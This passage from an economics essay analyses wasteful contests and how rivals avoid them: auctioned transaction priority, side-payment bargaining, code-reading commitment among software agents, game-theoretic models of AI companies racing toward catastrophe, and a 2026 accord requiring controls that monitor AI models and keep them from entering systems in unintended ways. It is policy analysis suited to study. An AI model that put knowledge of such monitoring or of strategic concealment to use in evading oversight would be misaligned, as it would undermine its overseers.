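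Miners would have spent much of that 100 on machines and electricity, which deposited ether leaves available for other uses. The remaining real costs include running the computers that check transactions and making the deposited ether harder to use for trading or lending. The newly created ether that pays the rewards is a transfer, because it reduces the share of the currency held by everyone who hasn't made a deposit.

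Competition over the order of transactions continued after Ethereum adopted staking. Öz and colleagues describe how specialist firms now bid at auction for the right to decide what goes into the next block. More traders compete on Ethereum than on Arbitrum, but Ethereum's market has also become more concentrated.

### When selling doesn't work

Someone has to control the advantage before they can sell it. Arbitrum can sell a head start because a single operator orders all its transactions and can delay those of anyone who hasn't paid. No stock exchange has that control over trading in American shares. Aquilina and colleagues count 16 exchanges and more than 50 other trading venues, so if one venue sold priority or traded in batches, firms could still race on the others. Hanson's space colonists have no one to buy an advantage from, because nobody owns the empty oases.

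A seller may also want to make the advantage larger. In Capponi and Zhu's model, revenue from selling to a single winner rises with the length of the head start. A computing platform that sold priority to AI agents could therefore profit by slowing down everyone else. Stock exchanges have a similar conflict of interest, since many earn money by renting traders space for their computers close to the exchange's own.

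If the buyers collude, the seller gets less money, but the low price doesn't use up any resources. The waste can return if the seller then sets the reserve price too high. Arbitrum processes transactions in order of arrival whenever nobody meets the reserve price, so the higher reserve price in February 2026 brought back the conditions for a race in most minutes of that week. An organizer that mainly wants to prevent waste should accept a low price instead of leaving the advantage unsold.

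Like bribes, the revenue can become a prize that people compete for. The Arbitrum DAO's members decide how to spend its money, which gives anyone who wants a share a reason to lobby them. The DAO may soon have more to spend, according to NewsBTC's *Arbitrum Fast Feed Proposal Would Route 97% Of Revenue To DAO Treasury* (2026).

How the seller distributes the revenue also matters. If Arbitrum returned the revenue to traders in proportion to how many transactions they sent, they would have a reason to send more copies. Committing the revenue in advance to a fixed purpose would leave less to compete for.

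## Agreements among rivals to spend less

Rivals can still make a deal when nobody controls the prize and so nobody can sell it. Two agents competing for a prize of 100 in a Tullock contest with r = 1 spend 50 between them, so each expects a profit of 25. If they divided the prize equally or tossed a coin for it, each would get 50 on average. One could also pay the other to stay out.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fail to make such deals. War is costly, so there is normally some division of the disputed territory or money that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that rational states fail to agree on one mainly because they gain by misrepresenting their strength, or because they can't commit to keeping a deal. A prize that can't be divided is a smaller obstacle, since states can settle the dispute with a payment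 or a coin toss.

### Why a deal can fail

Suppose A offers B a payment to stay out of the contest. B may be an ordinary agent with the same computing costs as A, or an efficient one with half those costs. If B refuses, the two learn each other's costs and then compete. An ordinary B would earn 25 and so would A, while an efficient B would earn 44 and leave A with 11. An ordinary B would therefore accept an offer of 25, but an efficient B would want 44.

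If A thinks B is 80 percent likely to be ordinary, offering 25 earns A 62 on average and offering 44 earns it 56. A therefore offers 25, which an efficient B rejects, so they compete one time in five. An efficient B can't prevent this by announcing its costs, because an ordinary B would make the same announcement.

Even when both agents know everything, B could take the payment and compete anyway. If A trusts the deal and spends nothing, B can win the whole prize with almost no effort. Repeated dealings help because A can punish B in later rounds. A third party can also help by holding the payment until the contest is over, provided it can tell whether B competed. A deal is especially likely to fail when one side is growing stronger. An agent that will have twice the compute next year can't credibly promise not to demand better terms then, so its rival may prefer to compete now. Fearon explains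 preventive wars in the same way.

Newcomers can also use up the savings. If joining costs 4, five agents enter the ordinary contest for a prize of 100. If the agents instead share the prize equally without competing, 25 will join. Together they spend 100 on joining, so the agreement saves nothing.

Agents may also spend heavily before they start to bargain. Suppose two agents expect to divide the prize according to the odds each would have in a contest. Their incentives are the same as in the contest itself, so each buys 25 chips at a cost of 1 per chip, and together they waste 50 even though the contest never takes place. An equal split would remove the incentive to buy chips, but an agent that already has more of them is unlikely to accept one, so the agents have to reach their deal before they start buying.

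### Experiments with side payments

In *Side-payments and the costs of conflict*, Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013) let one person offer another a payment to avoid a contest. If the deal is binding, theory predicts that the proposer offers barely more than the other person could expect from competing, and that the other person accepts. If it isn't binding, theory predicts that the proposer offers nothing and the two always compete.

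Binding offers reduced conflict, but people were worse at making these enforceable deals than theory predicts. Responders rejected 30 percent of the offers, even though proposers offered more than predicted. Non-binding offers also reduced waste, though by less, and people were better at making these unenforceable deals than theory predicts.

A related experiment, *When parity promotes peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), let two people agree to toss a coin for the prize. A much stronger contestant should refuse, because it expects to do better by competing. With r = 1, an agent prefers the contest to a coin toss if its costs are less than about 41 percent of its rival's. As predicted, the coin toss reduced conflict between evenly matched people, but it also reduced conflict between people of very different strength.

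### Would more capable agents settle more often?

More capable agents should be better at predicting how many resources they would use in a contest and at finding terms that suit both sides. Consistent with this, the language models that reasoned before answering fixed prices more often than others from the same developers.

Software agents may also have ways to commit themselves that people lack. In *Program equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied programs that can read each other's code before they act. In a contest, a program could spend nothing if its rival's code is identical to its own, and spend 25 otherwise. Two copies of this program would spend nothing, and neither owner could gain by switching to a different program.

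This works only if each agent can check that the code it reads is the code its rival is running. Checking is easiest for copies of one model, which also have less reason to refuse an equal split because their strengths are similar. Such agents would waste the most in a contest, but they may also be the most able to avoid that waste.

However, more capable agents still face Fearon's obstacles, because neither results from a mistake. An agent that is better at judging its rival's strength may also be better at hiding its own. The ability to commit can also cause conflict. If two agents each bind themselves to accept no less than 80 percent of the prize, they have to compete. And an agent that maximizes relative payoff gains nothing from splitting the savings equally, however capable it is.

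So greater capability should prevent contests that result from miscalculation. Whether it prevents other contests depends on whether agents can verify each other's strength and intentions, and whether they commit themselves to keeping promises or to making demands.

### A race with a shared danger

AI companies may have another reason to agree on restraint, because a disaster caused by one could harm all of them. The earliest well-known model of this problem is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each decides how many precautions to give up for speed. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Better information about one another's capabilities can also increase it, because a team that knows a rival is close has more reason to give up precautions.

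Teams in that model decide only once, so they can't respond to a rival's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

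In the model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever lasts until both have stopped.

A firm keeps going as long as the rate at which its own progress raises its profit exceeds the disaster rate. In one of the paper's examples, rivalry raises the disaster rate at which a firm stops. Progress increases the value of the market by 30 percent a year, and a firm level with its rival adds another 50 percent a year to its profit by taking market share, so it keeps going until the disaster rate reaches 80 percent a year. The disaster rate starts at 20 percent a year and takes about 3.5 years to reach that level. By then, there is a 78 percent chance that the disaster has already happened.

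If the two firms could bind themselves to a common stopping date, neither would gain market share by continuing. They would stop when the disaster rate reached 30 percent, after about one year, with a 22 percent chance of disaster. Without such an agreement, the leading firm stops between 1.9 and 3.5 years in every equilibrium.

The upper limit holds because each firm immediately sees when the other stops. At 3.5 years, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will prefer to stop too.

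### What happens when firms see each other late

Now suppose that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a disaster rate of 1 a year, so a continued race would last a year on average. Progress raises a firm's own profit at 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at 25 percent, and both firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. The possible outcomes are worth this much to a firm:

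| Outcome | Value, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until the disaster | 1.18 |
| The firm stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

If the average delay is long enough, stopping alone isn't worth the risk, and it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race forever. In this example the delay would have to exceed 15 years, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

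With a shorter delay, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, because the firm that continues gains ground until it learns that the other has stopped. Each therefore waits for the other to stop first, as in a war of attrition. When monitoring is fast, the technology advances past the threshold during this wait by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

Lack of trust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. Trust is the probability that the rival is instead rational and would stop after seeing the firm stop. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones:

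- **Low trust:** neither firm ever stops, in any equilibrium.
- **Medium trust:** two rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, and both are equilibria.
- **High trust:** a firm may be willing to stop first, and the chance that two rational firms race forever has an upper limit that falls as trust rises.

The boundaries depend on how quickly firms notice a stop. Their equations give the following minimum levels of trust for the example:

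| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6.9% | 30% |
| 1 year | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 3 months | 28.6% | 6.3% |

Two firms with 8 percent trust and a delay of four years are in the medium zone and could stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to one year, they meet neither condition and race until the disaster. If it cuts the delay to three months, they enter the high zone, because stopping first becomes worthwhile.

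More transparency can hurt at first because it makes waiting less costly. A firm that is due to stop together with its rival could keep going until it sees that the rival has stopped. If the rival is rational, waiting costs the firm 5.9 years of current profit when there is a four-year delay, but only 3.1 when the delay is one year. If the rival never stops, waiting saves the firm 0.44 years of profit in either case. If each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, waiting lowers its expected profit with the four-year delay but raises it with the one-year delay. With the shorter delay, both firms therefore wait for the other, and neither stops.

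These trust levels are low because the example's disaster rate is so high that even a small chance of ending the race is valuable. At 8 percent trust and a three-month delay, two rational firms still have up to about a 60 percent chance of racing forever. At 50 percent trust, that limit falls below half a percent.

The main model also assumes that the danger ends when the firms stop. If the technology they have already built stays dangerous, stopping does not remove the existing risk, so a firm considers only how much further progress would add to it. A severe but constant risk then gives the firm no reason to stop.

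### Pausing and starting again

Real companies can resume after a pause. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, so the firms can avoid all risk by pacing, which means advancing no faster than safety does.

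Suppose profits respond to progress as in the last example and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Racing then increases both firms' profits by 25 percent a year, and pacing increases them by 12.5 percent. Both firms are better off pacing if racing carries an effective disaster rate above 12.5 percent a year. But each firm also wants to pull ahead, so the outcome depends on the size of the danger. The firms race when it is low, while at high levels the pacing strategy is an equilibrium and the racing strategy is not. In between, both are equilibria, so two firms might race only because each expects the other to. Faster safety research and a lower discount rate both make pacing easier to sustain.

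The model then adds a lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see the capability. A longer lag lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, which makes breaking away from pacing more tempting.

A shorter lag helps in this model, whereas faster detection can backfire in *Racing to Ruin*. Each firm here knows that its rival is rational, so it has no reason to delay a pause to find out what kind of rival it faces. A firm that pauses also risks less, because it can start again if its rival doesn't pause. A company that doubts its competitors' intentions and can't easily restart is closer to the firms in *Racing to Ruin*.

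### Separating the contest from the shared danger

A developer may race because it wants to win, or because it bears only part of the risk it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls the second reason the hazard externality and calculates how much each contributes.

In the model, three companies go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It spends a fixed 5 percent on safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. Arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any company wipes out the gains of all three.

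The central quantity is how much cumulative danger one more month of delay removes. A company slows down until that amount has fallen to a certain hurdle:

1. With N companies, each is responsible for 1/N of the industry's danger, so it counts only 1/N of the danger that its own delay removes.
2. Arriving a month earlier is worth d to it because future gains count for less.
3. Arriving a month earlier also improves its odds of winning, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here κ measures how strongly a lead affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain.
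4. Setting the cost equal to the two gains and multiplying by N gives a hurdle of N·d + κ(N − 1)π.
5. A common rule that applies to every company counts all the danger and leaves everyone's odds unchanged, so its hurdle is only d.

With Gan's numbers, the hurdle is 0.25 percent a month under a common rule and 8.3 percent a month for racing companies. The contest accounts for 7.5 percentage points of the higher figure.

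| What makes companies race | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after the hazard externality closes only 39 percent, and the average is 65 percent. The order matters because the two causes reinforce each other. A company that counts only a third of the danger gives winning three times as much relative weight.

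The inputs are assumptions, not estimates of what real companies would do. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and sets κ to produce that share. The model therefore calculates what a common rule would change if the race took 18 months, but doesn't predict that it would take that long.

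The 69 months depend on further assumptions, including that compute doubles every six months. Because compute grows that fast, companies under the common rule can cut their research share about 800-fold and still take less than four times as long to finish. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the gap falls from 65 to 44 percent. A common rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would reduce the risk only from 75 to 47 percent.

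In the model, publishing every research finding immediately would slow companies as much as the common rule would. No company could get ahead, and each would take into account all the danger its research added, because that research would advance everyone's technology. In practice, publication would slow companies less, because they would publish late and keep some work private. Foreign rivals could also use the findings.

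A company that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly. A voluntary promise by all of them to slow down would not hold, since each would gain by speeding up again.

The common rule maximizes the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out what customers gain from better AI and the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh report that some critics of slowing down warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

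### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The main agreement among AI companies so far concerns safety checks. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its text, most of which appears in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and asks each company for four layers of control:

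- Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
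- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements for now. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

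Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Each company gains as much as before from arriving early. Extra safety work could even make companies go faster, because it makes speed less dangerous. When companies in Gan's model must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5, they raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, the most they can.

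But even with that faster race, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 percent. If the accord led companies to do much more safety research, it could reduce the danger considerably without slowing anyone down, but it would not reduce the compute that they put into the race.

The administration did not present the accord as a way to slow development. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on the same day Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

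The audits might still help the companies reach an agreement on speed. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint depends on what each firm knows about the other, and outside auditors could supply that information. Under the accord as written, though, the auditors report to the audited company's own board and check whether safety controls work, not how fast the company is advancing. The companies could discuss pace at their regular meetings.

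The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, has proposed a treaty that would limit computing directly. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty would cover any cluster at least as powerful as 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. A technical body would track chips and verify their use, and signatories could request inspections of one another.

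Those provisions address both of Fearon's problems, since inspections reveal private information and make it harder to break a promise unnoticed. But an executive council would have to approve each inspection unanimously. Its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own computers.
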